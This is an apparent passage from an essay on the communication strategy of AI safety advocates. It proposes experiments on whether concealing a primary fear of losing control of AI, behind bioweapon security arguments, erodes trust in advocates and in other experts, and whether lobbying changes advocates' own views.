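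Security arguments may still work for AI. Americans had been arguing about climate change along party lines for years, so a reader who recognised the subject may have stopped paying attention after the first sentence, whereas many legislators had no settled opinion about AI when advocates first met them. Singh and Swanson's participants, who were paid 30 cents each, were not representative of the country and were even less like members of Congress. But an advocate who hides her main fear because she is sure security arguments work better is relying on an advantage that did not appear in these experiments.

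### An experiment closer to the AI dispute

None of the experiments described here tested AI safety advocates. The experiments on scientists measured trust in a speaker whose views participants could read, and the experiments on framing measured emotions or opinions about a policy, not trust. In the land negotiation, people did discover that they had been deceived, but the deceiver was someone trying to buy their land cheaply.

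A better test would give everyone the same briefing on AI and bioweapons. One group would hear at the start that the speaker fears losing control of AI more, a second would learn this from a news report a week later, and a comparison group would learn that bioweapons really were her main concern. If trust fell only in the second group, the cause would be her failure to disclose the fear earlier. If it also fell in the first group, some people must dislike the fear itself, and being candid about it would also reduce trust.

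Everyone could then hear a biologist give a second briefing on pathogens. If people who had just read the news report trusted the biologist less than the comparison group did, the report would have made them distrust someone who had done nothing to earn it. The researchers would also need to ask about the bioweapon danger, because people might stop trusting the advocate but still believe what she had taught them.

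Testing whether advocates persuade themselves would take longer. Researchers could ask new recruits to confidentially rank the dangers of AI, ask again after a year of briefing officials, and compare them with recruits who had spent the year on research. The year's events would affect both groups, so a shift among the lobbyists alone would suggest that lobbying had changed their views. But recruits who chose lobbying might already have been more open to changing their minds. Assigning the jobs at random would address this, if employers were willing.
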